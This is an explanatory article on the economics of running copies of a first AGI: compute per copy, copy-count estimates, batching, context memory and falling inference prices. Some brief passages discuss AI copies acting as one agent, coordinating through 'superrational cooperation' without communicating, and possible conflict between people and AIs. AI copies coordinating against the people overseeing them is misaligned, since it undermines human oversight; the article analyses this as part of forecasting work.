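# Whether copies of the first AGI would be nearly free, and whether they would share one body of knowledge

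## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median human. An AGI would be software, which can run in many places at once, so people who write about AGI often imagine many such systems working side by side. They often claim that copies of the first AGI would be nearly free and that the copies would share one body of knowledge.

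One claim is that once the first AGI exists, further copies cost almost nothing. A developer trains one model at great expense, then runs a thousand copies to do a thousand jobs without a second round of training. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, states the claim most boldly: once a firm has one top AI engineer, "the marginal copy costs pennies". Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each.

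The other claim, usually raised as an objection to figures like that, is that the copies would share their knowledge and behave as one system, so it is a mistake to count them as separate agents. Suppose a thousand copies of one model start work in a thousand different offices, and each learns something different. A day later, each copy might know all thousand things or only the one it learned. People who raise the objection expect the knowledge to spread to every copy, because computers can exchange it at the speed of the internet. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", as reported by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

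### Models, instances and tokens

Current AI systems are built on neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by connections. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they hold what the model has learned. To set them, the developer trains the network by feeding examples through it, measuring its errors, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating the process an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the one-time calculation that produces the weights. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) likens the result to a lossy compression of the web. A great deal of what people have written influences the weights, but the model does not keep all of it word for word.

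An instance is one running session of a model. Many instances can use the same stored weights, but they differ in their context, which is the text and other data available to each while it works. The context includes the instructions, any documents the instance has opened, and what it has written so far. Its length is limited and is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.

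The context limit has grown a great deal. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 100,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023, 2 million for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that even 16,000 to 50,000 tokens can hold an elaborate literary work. But developers usually freeze the weights when training ends, so anything an instance learns on the job is held only in its context and is lost when the session ends unless a person or a program saves it.

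Inference is the use of a model after training, and inference compute is the computation used each time an instance runs. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a continuing marginal cost, and notes that providers commonly charge by the token. The amount of inference compute depends on the task and the model. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more than systems that answer at once.

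In this debate, a "copy" usually means another instance that can do one more worker's job. A duplicate of the weights is not a copy in this sense, because it is only a file and does no work by itself.

### What a copy costs

When people talk about the cost of "copying" an AGI, they conflate three costs: duplicating the file, keeping the hardware that runs it, and paying for the work it does.

Copying a model's file costs little compared with the hardware that runs it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and the copy would be exact. Another instance often doesn't need its own copy, because a group of chips that has loaded the weights once can run many instances together. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, makes a comparison with ordinary software in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June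 2023* (2023). He says a buyer can have as many copies of Microsoft Windows as Microsoft will license, but with hardware it matters how much the buyer spends.

A model can run only when its weights are loaded into the memory of working chips, and each instance also needs memory for its own context and a share of the chips' time. A given set of chips can run only a limited number of instances at a useful speed. The owner can add instances without new equipment until the chips reach that limit, and then has to buy or rent more. Idle chips also cost the owner money, and running instances on them means giving up other uses. One alternative Shulman mentions is using part of the available compute to train a larger AI instead of running more instances of the existing one.

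Running a copy also takes electricity, because each token requires calculation. *Photons = Tokens* uses a working figure of 0.0005 watt-hours per token, at which a million tokens would need half a kilowatt-hour. The right figure for an AGI could be quite different, and electricity is only part of the cost. But a given task would use about the same amount of electricity whether the first copy did it or the thousandth. A customer who rents a model by the token pays a single price that covers both the hardware and the electricity.

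A little algebra shows where the cost claim is safe and where it needs evidence. Let *F* be the cost of training, *N* the number of copies, and *m* the cost of the hardware and the work for one copy over a year. The owner spends *F* + *Nm* in the first year, so the average cost of a copy is *F*/*N* + *m*. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays where it is. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more copy once the first exists, is simply *m*. With invented figures of $1 billion for training and $10,000 a year for running a copy, the average comes to $1,010,000 at a thousand copies and $11,000 at a million. It never falls below $10,000. (In practice *m* may itself change with scale, since chips bought in bulk may be cheaper and chips in short supply dearer.)

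So copying the file is nearly free, and training is nearly free per copy once enough copies share the expense. Whether a copy that does a job is nearly free depends on *m* and on what *m* is compared with, such as a worker's salary or the price of the software people already use. *What fully automated firms will look like* uses more than one of these senses. It puts the cost of a copy at pennies, but it also says that an AI in a given role will cost as much as the compute it consumes, and it imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on inference for a single AI chief executive. These figures are consistent if the pennies cover only duplication and the billions cover the work, but a reader who sees only the first figure will underestimate the budget.

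### How instances can share what they learn

The same essay lists three ways for a central AI to absorb what its copies have learned: explicit summaries, internal representations, and changes to the weights. These are also the three channels through which instances in general can share knowledge, and they differ in what they carry and how long it lasts.

The deepest way to share knowledge between instances is to change the weights. The developer collects Monday's experience from all thousand instances and uses it to compute a gradient, a list of small changes to make to the weights. If the instances all run the same model, each can compute its own gradient, and the developer can average these and apply the result to every instance's weights. Genewein and colleagues list this exchange of raw learning signals among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Every instance that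 loads the new weights starts with the lesson built in, so it takes up no room in the context. The difficulty is adding new knowledge without damaging the old, a problem researchers call continual learning.

A second channel carries internal numerical states. As a model reads, it turns each token into long lists of numbers that it uses in later calculations. One instance could send these numbers to another, which could then continue as if it had read the text itself. The receiver can use the numbers only if it represents information in the same way, so this works most naturally between instances with identical weights. The transfer doesn't change the receiver's weights, and its effect lasts as long as the receiver keeps the numbers.

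An extreme case is to copy an instance's entire memory. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital computers allow this without loss, which makes it easy to start many instances that share a past as well as a program. This does not answer the Tuesday question, because copying one memory a thousand times produces a thousand instances that all know what one instance learned on Monday. Combining what a thousand different instances learned on Monday requires merging, which is a different operation from copying.

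The simplest channel is text or other files, such as messages, shared notes, or a database that every instance can search. Text works between different models, and people can read it. But the receiver gets only what the sender writes down, and reading it takes up context. Suppose each of the thousand instances writes a thousand-token note on Monday evening. An instance that reads all the notes takes in a million tokens, which fills half of a 2-million-token window before it starts Tuesday's work. If every instance does this, the group reads about a billion tokens. An instance that searches the notes only when it needs one would read far less, but it would miss anything it didn't search for.

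### What "one system" can mean

A group of instances is one system in the full sense if an observer can predict its behavior by treating it as a single agent, because its members share knowledge, goals and decisions. People on both sides of the argument often mean only that the instances share one of these three, or that they tend to make the same mistakes.

*What fully automated firms will look like* is mostly about knowledge. It predicts that a firm staffed by AIs will look from outside like a "unified intelligence", because ideas will spread through it immediately and intact. But AIs can share knowledge without sharing goals. Two instances with identical weights and identical files on the housing market could press for opposite results if one represented the buyer of a house and the other represented the seller.

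The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counts minds by their values. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs, and calls the whole population "basically 10 minds". His count would be the same even if no copy knew what the others had done. Copies that share goals may also fail to act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "miscoordination" for actors who share a goal but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. An example would be two instances sent to repair the same program that keep undoing each other's changes.

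Copies can also make joint decisions without sharing knowledge. A central instance could give the others orders without explaining its reasons. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* raises another possibility, superrational cooperation, in which copies coordinate without communicating. Each copy knows that the others think as it does, works out what they will choose, and acts accordingly. This depends on the copies reasoning from similar premises. An instance that has learned something the others haven't may reach a different conclusion, and the others would have no way of knowing.

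Copies of a model can make the same mistake without communicating or planning to. According to Brown, Hinton's point was that many copies of a model can run on different hardware and do exactly the same thing. That includes making the same errors. If training has left a model with a false belief about the dose of a drug, instances in a thousand hospitals may all give the same wrong advice. Conversely, instances of several different models might pool everything they know and still make different mistakes.

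The word "agent" can refer to a single instance or a group of instances. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and they allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. They set the bar that high partly to avoid having to define the boundary between an individual and a collective. They also draw on philosophical work on group agency, in which a company can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. On that view, a group of instances could be one agent even if its members had different aims.

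### Why the claims do not conflict

Either the cost claim or the one-system claim could be true without the other. Even if the thousand instances all know the same things, their owner still needs chips and electricity for every one of them. Genewein and colleagues name this among the likely obstacles to larger AI groups, since compute and energy have to grow with the group. Sharing knowledge adds to the cost, because training the instances on updates or having them read shared notes also takes compute. Conversely, if copies were very expensive, the few that ran might still act as one system.

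The objection is about how to count copies, and the right count depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know how much work gets done should count a thousand workers, even if they amount to a single agent, because they can do a thousand jobs in parallel. Someone who wants the copies to check one another's answers should ask how many mistakes they share, because if they share nearly all of them, a thousand reviewers will catch few more errors than one would. Someone worried about a conflict between people and AIs should ask whether the copies have the same goals and can decide together, which they might do even if they know quite different things.

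## Estimates of how many copies the first AGI's owner could run

When the first AGI finishes training, its developer can run copies on the chips it already owns or rents for training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, notes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation), while running one copy takes only a few dozen. A developer that trained on 50,000 GPUs and needed 50 per copy could start 1,000 copies the day after training finished, without buying more chips.

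The leftover chips strengthen the case for cheap copies. For at least the first batch, the owner has already paid the hardware part of *m*, the yearly cost of running a copy. Estimates of the size of that batch range from tens of thousands to billions of copies.

### Why extra compute can pay twice

A developer can justify spending far more on a training run than anyone would spend on educating one engineer, because the training benefits every copy of the model, while twenty years of education produces only one engineer. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that an owner who doubles the total compute gets more than twice the output. Twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, and the extra training makes each copy better at turning inference compute into useful work.

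The argument relies on a trade-off that developers already make between training and inference compute. They can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They can also train less and use more inference, for example by having a weaker model try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Let *T* be the training compute, *I* the inference compute, and *c* the number of tenfold cuts in inference that one tenfold increase in training allows. If output also doubles whenever *I* doubles, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with considerable uncertainty, and works through four cases, labelled A to D, with compute measured in arithmetic operations.

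| Model | Training compute | Inference compute | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C has the same inference compute as A, but better training doubles its output. Model D combines the two changes and produces four times the output of A for twice the total compute, so each unit of output takes half as much compute. If *c* were one half, the same doubling would give about 2.8 times the output, which is a smaller return but still an increasing one.

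The returns can't increase forever, because the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, more training no longer makes up for less inference. Producing a token also takes at least one operation, however well the model is trained. Epoch AI therefore expects returns to increase for only some number of doublings. The argument also assumes that prices are fixed and that twice as many copies do twice the work. Critics dispute the second assumption, arguing that copies of one model think too much alike.

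### Dividing the compute by the needs of one copy

Most estimates of the number of copies come from one division:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Cold Takes estimates that several hundred million copies could be run. It assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. It also assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google.

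The result is a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once could be quite different. If the training run lasted 100 days, the chips used for it could perform about 10²³ operations a second, enough to run more than a billion copies at once for as long as the owner kept the chips on.

Both inputs are rough. They draw on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain and other biological yardsticks to guess how much compute advanced AI might need. The compute assumed for running each copy, 10¹⁴ operations a second, is about a tenth of the report's central figure. Using the central figure would cut the 300 million copies to 30 million. The training figure is about ten times the compute available by 2036 in the report's central forecast.

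The table compares four other ways of filling in the formula, which give different answers. In each, a copy is either something that uses as much compute as a brain or something that produces 10 tokens a second, roughly the combined pace of a person's speech, writing and inner monologue.

| Starting point | Main assumption | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 | The ratio of training compute to compute per token never changes | About 10,000 |
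| The human brain | A copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the owner has just spent 2 × 10²⁹ operations on a 100-day training run | About 23 million |
| The chips a leading developer might have in 2030 | About 100 million chips equal to Nvidia's H100, each producing 2.6 tokens a second from a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | About 26 million |
| ChatGPT's traffic in 2024, some 9 million tokens a second | Compute grows 10,000-fold and the cost of a token stays flat | About 9 billion |

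The GPT-3 method is the hardest to defend because it assumes a fixed ratio between training compute and compute per token. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so training compute rises faster than compute per token. If they increase the weights and the training text tenfold each, training compute rises a hundredfold, compute per token rises tenfold, and the chips can run ten times as many copies as before. The traffic method overestimates the number of copies because it assumes that compute per token stays the same as the model grows more capable. Across a wider spread of dates and assumptions, the most likely range is from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies, with most results towards the upper end. The lower end would be like adding the professionals of one mid-sized city to the economy. A hundred million copies, each as productive as an American worker,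 would nearly double the US full-time workforce.

These methods mostly count only the chips that trained the model, or a fleet that one developer might own, but there is a good case for counting more. If an AGI can do any remote job, its owner can earn more from computing time than the cloud companies' other customers can, and so could outbid them for chips. If two developers have AGI, they will bid against each other, but the chips will run AGIs whoever wins. Expansion would take time, however, because cloud companies have long contracts with existing customers, and the owner has to find buyers for the AGI's work before it has the money to expand. A government might also insist that the model run only on secure machines. Estimates based on the training chips are therefore reasonable for the first months but poor for the years after.

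### Counting in tokens

For a language model, the calculation can start from the length of its training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI used about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the length of its training text as 300 billion tokens. Dividing the operations by the weights and the tokens gives about 6 operations per weight per token. Generating a token takes only about 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes those 2 plus about 4 more to trace each error back through the network and work out how to adjust the weights.

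Each token therefore takes about three times as much compute in training as in use. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, the same amount of compute can later generate about 45 trillion. A copy that runs continuously at 10 tokens a second generates about 315 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion is enough to run about 143,000 copies for a year. If each job needs 100 times as many tokens, because the copy has to reason at length or repeatedly makes mistakes and starts again, the number falls to about 1,400.

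This result depends on how much training the model had and how many tokens a copy needs to do its job. It doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model with twice as many weights takes twice as much compute both to train and to run, and the two effects cancel.

The gap between 143,000 and 300 million copies, a factor of about 2,200, is due to the length of training. At 10 tokens a second, a copy that uses 10¹⁴ operations a second uses 10¹³ per token, which is what a model with 5 trillion weights would need. Training such a model with 10³⁰ operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, or 2,200 times the 15 trillion in the example. No one has that much human text, so most of the training would have to consist of something else, such as practice on problems or in simulated environments. If AGI turned out to need little training, the chips left over from training it would run fewer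 copies, although the owner could buy more chips with the money saved.

An owner's total stock of chips may matter more than the chips it used for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could have deployed about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025 with GPT-5, its leading model that year. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimates how many tokens GPT-5 produces in a day, using two methods. The first starts from computing power. According to press reports, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which would allow about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that makes between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second method starts from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to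 the model, come to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gives Epoch AI a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It then estimates, again in two ways, how many tokens make up one person's working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If one of GPT-5's tokens were worth one of a person's, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would for the same work. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has timed people and models on the same software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The headline figure of 7 million comes from combining the two approaches.

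A "worker" here means the work one person does in a day on tasks that the model can already do. Epoch AI says that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 cannot do with any number of tokens. The figure would come closer to a true headcount as models became able to do more of those tasks.

In the token example, a copy that runs continuously at 10 tokens a second produces 864,000 tokens a day, near the bottom of the range from METR's tasks. If each copy produced tokens at the top of that range, the number of copies would fall from 143,000 to about 15,000. The hundredfold case would apply only to work that takes far more deliberation than those tasks. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's chips would generate the example's 45 trillion tokens in less than two and a half days. A leading developer that used all its chips to run copies could therefore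 run far more than the training chips alone suggest, unless the AGI was a much larger model than GPT-5.

The choice of yardstick matters a good deal too. If one divides the same 10²⁵ operations a day by the 10¹⁵ a second that some researchers attribute to the brain, OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers, one seventieth of the token-based figure. (Epoch AI gives the gap as about 500-fold, which doesn't match its own numbers.)

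### Models that think for longer

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, the first and biggest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 made it possible to improve results by spending more compute on each question, known as inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that ten times the inference compute improves a model about as much as five times the pre-training compute. If developers reached human level mostly by increasing inference compute, the first AGI would be much more expensive to run than earlier trends implied.

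If a model needs 100 times the inference compute for every task, the chips that trained it can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated that a developer could run "millions" of copies of a new model on its training chips. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would reduce that to tens of thousands. Ord adds that one could equally picture the original number of copies working 100 times more slowly. The amount of work done each day is the same either way.

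Each tenfold increase in inference could also raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times, and Ord thinks that for a while the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could still study such a system, and its developer could show it to political leaders, before it became cheap enough to change the economy. The high cost would also slow the feedback loop in which an owner runs copies at a profit and spends the profit on chips for more copies.

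It is less clear whether developers would keep paying so much for inference. Ord compares spending on pre-training and inference over a model's lifetime. Leaving out constants, pre-training compute is the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and inference compute is the number of weights times the number of tokens the model generates. With 10 trillion training tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens each, inference overtakes pre-training after 10 billion answers. (Counting 6 operations for training and 2 for inference, as above, raises this to 30 billion.) Once inference makes up most of the total cost, ten times the pre-training raises that total about threefold, because a bigger training run usually produces a bigger model that costs more to run, whereas ten times the inference raises it almost tenfold. A developer with many customers therefore has a strong reason to shift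 compute from inference back to pre-training.

One method for doing that has worked in AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead and a search that explores many moves ahead. DeepMind had the program play itself using the search, trained the network to predict the search's results, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The network alone reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. The training therefore gave the network much of the benefit of search without the computation a search requires, but the gap of more than 2,000 points shows how much the program still depended on search. Ord considers it unclear whether the method would work for language models, where most questions have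 no equivalent of a win or loss to learn from.

The hundredfold figure also need not apply to every task. An owner can use 1,000 times the usual compute on a deep mathematical problem and no extra compute on an easy letter. The cost of running a copy would depend on the task, and an AGI might become cheaper than human clerks years before it became cheaper than human mathematicians. Still, a developer racing to be first would probably use whatever mix of training and inference reached AGI soonest, which seems likely to favour a system that is expensive to run at first.

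### What an hour of work might cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the most pessimistic account of running costs. They estimate a 0.4 per cent chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They get this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, including enough chips, capable robots and no major war. They give the lowest probability, 16 per cent, to an AGI able to replace one person costing less than $25 an hour to run.

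They also start from the brain, but they think the usual figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second is far too low. They multiply it by about 1,000 because a real neuron is much more complex than a unit in an artificial network, and cite an experiment in which researchers needed about 1,000 artificial units to imitate one neuron. They multiply again by about 100 because a neuron, which can fire about 100 times a second, also has to compute when not to fire. The result is between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second. An H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they assume a large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour. Running one AGI would then take 100,000 to 1 million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

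Part of their grid of possible costs follows, with the amounts recalculated from the same rental price.

| Operations a second for one AGI | Cost per hour at 2023 prices | If compute becomes 10 times cheaper | If compute becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
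| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect compute per dollar to improve between 10 and 100 times by 2043, as chip makers run up against physical limits. They estimate that electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour at 10²¹ operations a second. On these figures, an AGI could cost $25 an hour only if it needed at most about a thousandth of the compute they attribute to the brain. They think this is possible but unlikely, and suggest some ways it could happen. For example, an AGI in a call centre wouldn't need to run the parts of a mind that handle smell, balance and most of sight, and it could do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons.

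Models already in use give a further reason to doubt the upper rows. At 100 to 600 billion operations a token, GPT-5 would need 1 to 6 trillion operations a second to produce 10 tokens a second. Even at 1,000 tokens a second, it would need fewer than 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the same chips would cost between $0.25 and $1.50 an hour if they ran at full efficiency. In practice they run well below that, and sellers add a margin. The full-efficiency cost is at least a hundred thousand times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure for a single AGI. GPT-5 can't do most jobs, and a system that could might need far more compute, so the comparison doesn't refute their figure. But it shows that a machine can do a good deal of skilled work with far less compute than they attribute to a brain. On some tasks, the machine is already cheaper than a person. Epoch AI puts an hour's worth of debugging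 at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for an engineer.

Running costs also fall over time as hardware and methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute for the same money, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given task about threefold. Together, these should cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. Work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight, and a little under $1,000 in ten. Customer prices have recently fallen even faster, though competition between sellers accounts for part of the drop.

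If savings grew fourfold each year, they would offset a hundredfold increase in inference in a little over three years. An AGI that cost $250,000 an hour would reach $25 an hour in less than seven years, and one that cost $2.5 million an hour would take a little over eight. If the trend held, even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' costs would delay AGI at $25 an hour by less than a decade after the first such system ran. They think the most plausible route to that price combines compute that is 10 to 100 times cheaper with an AGI that needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than the brain. But they call whether an AGI could need so little compute an open question, whereas Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from savings that researchers have already measured on existing models.

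Genewein and colleagues warn that more capable systems may need much more compute than their projection assumes, and that much useful work may require the newest model. In cyber-defence, for instance, cheaper AI helps attackers as well as defenders, so both sides may use more of it. Developers may also use a large share of their new compute for research instead of running models for customers. The estimate of the yearly saving in inference compute is also based on less than a decade of measurements. The warning about newer models matters most for the first AGI, because it will be at the frontier when it appears and its owner will have to run it before later savings reduce the compute it needs.

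### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

The estimates are good for showing how a change in one input affects the number of copies. If each job takes 100 times as many tokens, the owner can run 1 per cent as many copies, whatever the other inputs are. The estimates are much less reliable for the number itself, because estimates of the compute one copy needs range from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ operations a second, a factor of 10 million, and nobody can measure it before an AGI exists. Averaging the results doesn't help. The four answers in the earlier table average about 2.3 billion copies, but nearly all of that comes from the one that assumes tokens get no more expensive.

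Another weakness of hourly cost estimates is that they use current chip rental prices. If a group of chips could do a skilled worker's job, many companies would want those chips, and the rent would tend to rise towards the value of the work until manufacturers made enough chips to meet demand. A copy could then be expensive to rent even if it needed very little compute.

A count of copies also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. An owner with enough compute for a million copies might sometimes prefer 100,000 that work ten times as fast, and the formula treats the two fleets as equal. The faster fleet would finish a long proof sooner, because each step depends on the one before. It would save little time on a drug trial, which is mostly spent waiting for patients to respond.

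## What it has cost to run frontier systems

No one has run an AGI, but companies run the best current models for millions of customers. Their prices and their customers' bills are the closest we have to a measurement of *m*, the yearly cost of running one copy. They show that a given level of ability has become cheaper, while the best available work has often become more expensive.

### Why a second user is cheap

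To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Once it has read them, it can do the same arithmetic for other users in almost no extra time. Providers therefore batch requests from many users, producing one token for each of them on every pass through the weights.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip whose users all have short contexts:

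time per token = *pW*/*R* or 2*Wb*/*S*, whichever is larger

Here *W* is the number of weights, *p* the number of bytes per weight, *R* the bytes the chip can read per second, *S* the operations it can do per second, and *b* the number of users it serves at once. The first term is the time spent reading, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. Only the second grows with the number of users.

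The table applies the formula to an invented model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each. The chip, roughly an H100, reads 3 trillion bytes a second, does 10¹⁵ operations a second, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens a second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 milliseconds | 50 | $11.11 |
| 2 | 20 milliseconds | 50 | $5.56 |
| 100 | 20 milliseconds | 50 | $0.11 |
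| 333 | 20 milliseconds | 50 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | 60 milliseconds | 17 | $0.03 |

Each additional user, up to about the 333rd, adds nothing to the rent and slows nobody down. At that point the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the chip can't produce any more tokens in total. Each new user then slows down all the others, and Erdil concludes that the provider should send further requests to another machine. The first user there costs the full $2 an hour until others arrive to share it.

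Assuming an H100 rents for $4 an hour, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, estimates that real serving software costs $7.96 per million tokens when the chip handles one request at a time and $0.063 when its batch is full. A provider can give each user faster answers by spreading a model over more chips, but this raises the cost per token. In Erdil's model, the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

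An extra copy is free while a server has room. An owner who wants a million copies will fill every server, and each copy will then cost its share of a busy machine. Batching makes that share small, but estimates that divide a chip's operations by the operations one copy needs already include this saving, because they assume the chip is fully busy.

### How context uses up memory

Each user also needs memory. To avoid processing the whole context again for every new token, the server stores two lists of numbers for each token in each layer of the network. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) gives the size of this store:

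memory = 2 × users × context length × bytes per number × layers × length of each list

Suppose the invented model has 60 layers and lists of 6,000 numbers, at two bytes a number. Each token of context then takes about 1.4 megabytes. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has 20 left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 14,000 tokens. The chip can serve 14 users with 1,000 tokens each, far fewer than 333. The cost per million tokens therefore rises from $0.03 to about $0.79.

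Newer designs store much less per token. Verma reports room for 245,088 tokens of context with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. That would fit 245 users with 1,000 tokens each, but only two with 100,000 each.

*What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) shows this limit in a test that ran Huginn, an experimental model that passes each token through the same layers several times, on a single consumer graphics card. The card had room for only 1,328 tokens of context, or two of the test's requests, so raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 64 left total output at 17 or 18 tokens a second. The software contributed to the problem by reserving about twice as much memory per token as it used.

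An AGI doing a person's job would probably need a long context to keep track of days or weeks of work. Estimates of how many copies could run could therefore be too high if they consider only arithmetic and not context length.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI reported the steepest price declines. It tracked the price per token of models that reached given scores on six benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores it tracked, prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, so Epoch AI doubted they would last.

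A price per token can mislead, however, because a reasoning model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in the earlier figures, and adds that developers may have tuned their models to the tests or trained them on the answers.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by pricing the whole test. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best score for the money, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The programming estimate is the weakest, with only 21 price points. In science, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

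Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and best models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers built bigger models and had them reason for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on the science test would have improved at about half the rate if spending had stayed constant, so some of the apparent progress in ability came from spending more on each answer.

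*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower fall, based on 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Other reasonable ways of measuring ability give central estimates between 29 and 59 per cent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price at constant ability did not fall between January and July 2026.

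A 40 per cent annual fall divides prices by about 1.7 each year, far less than the factor of 5 to 10 reported by Gundlach and colleagues. One reason is that Zhu averages over all models on sale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow those that give the best value. But even in Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above a given level of capability fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different dates, and Zhu measures the price of tokens while Gundlach and colleagues measure the price of completing a test.

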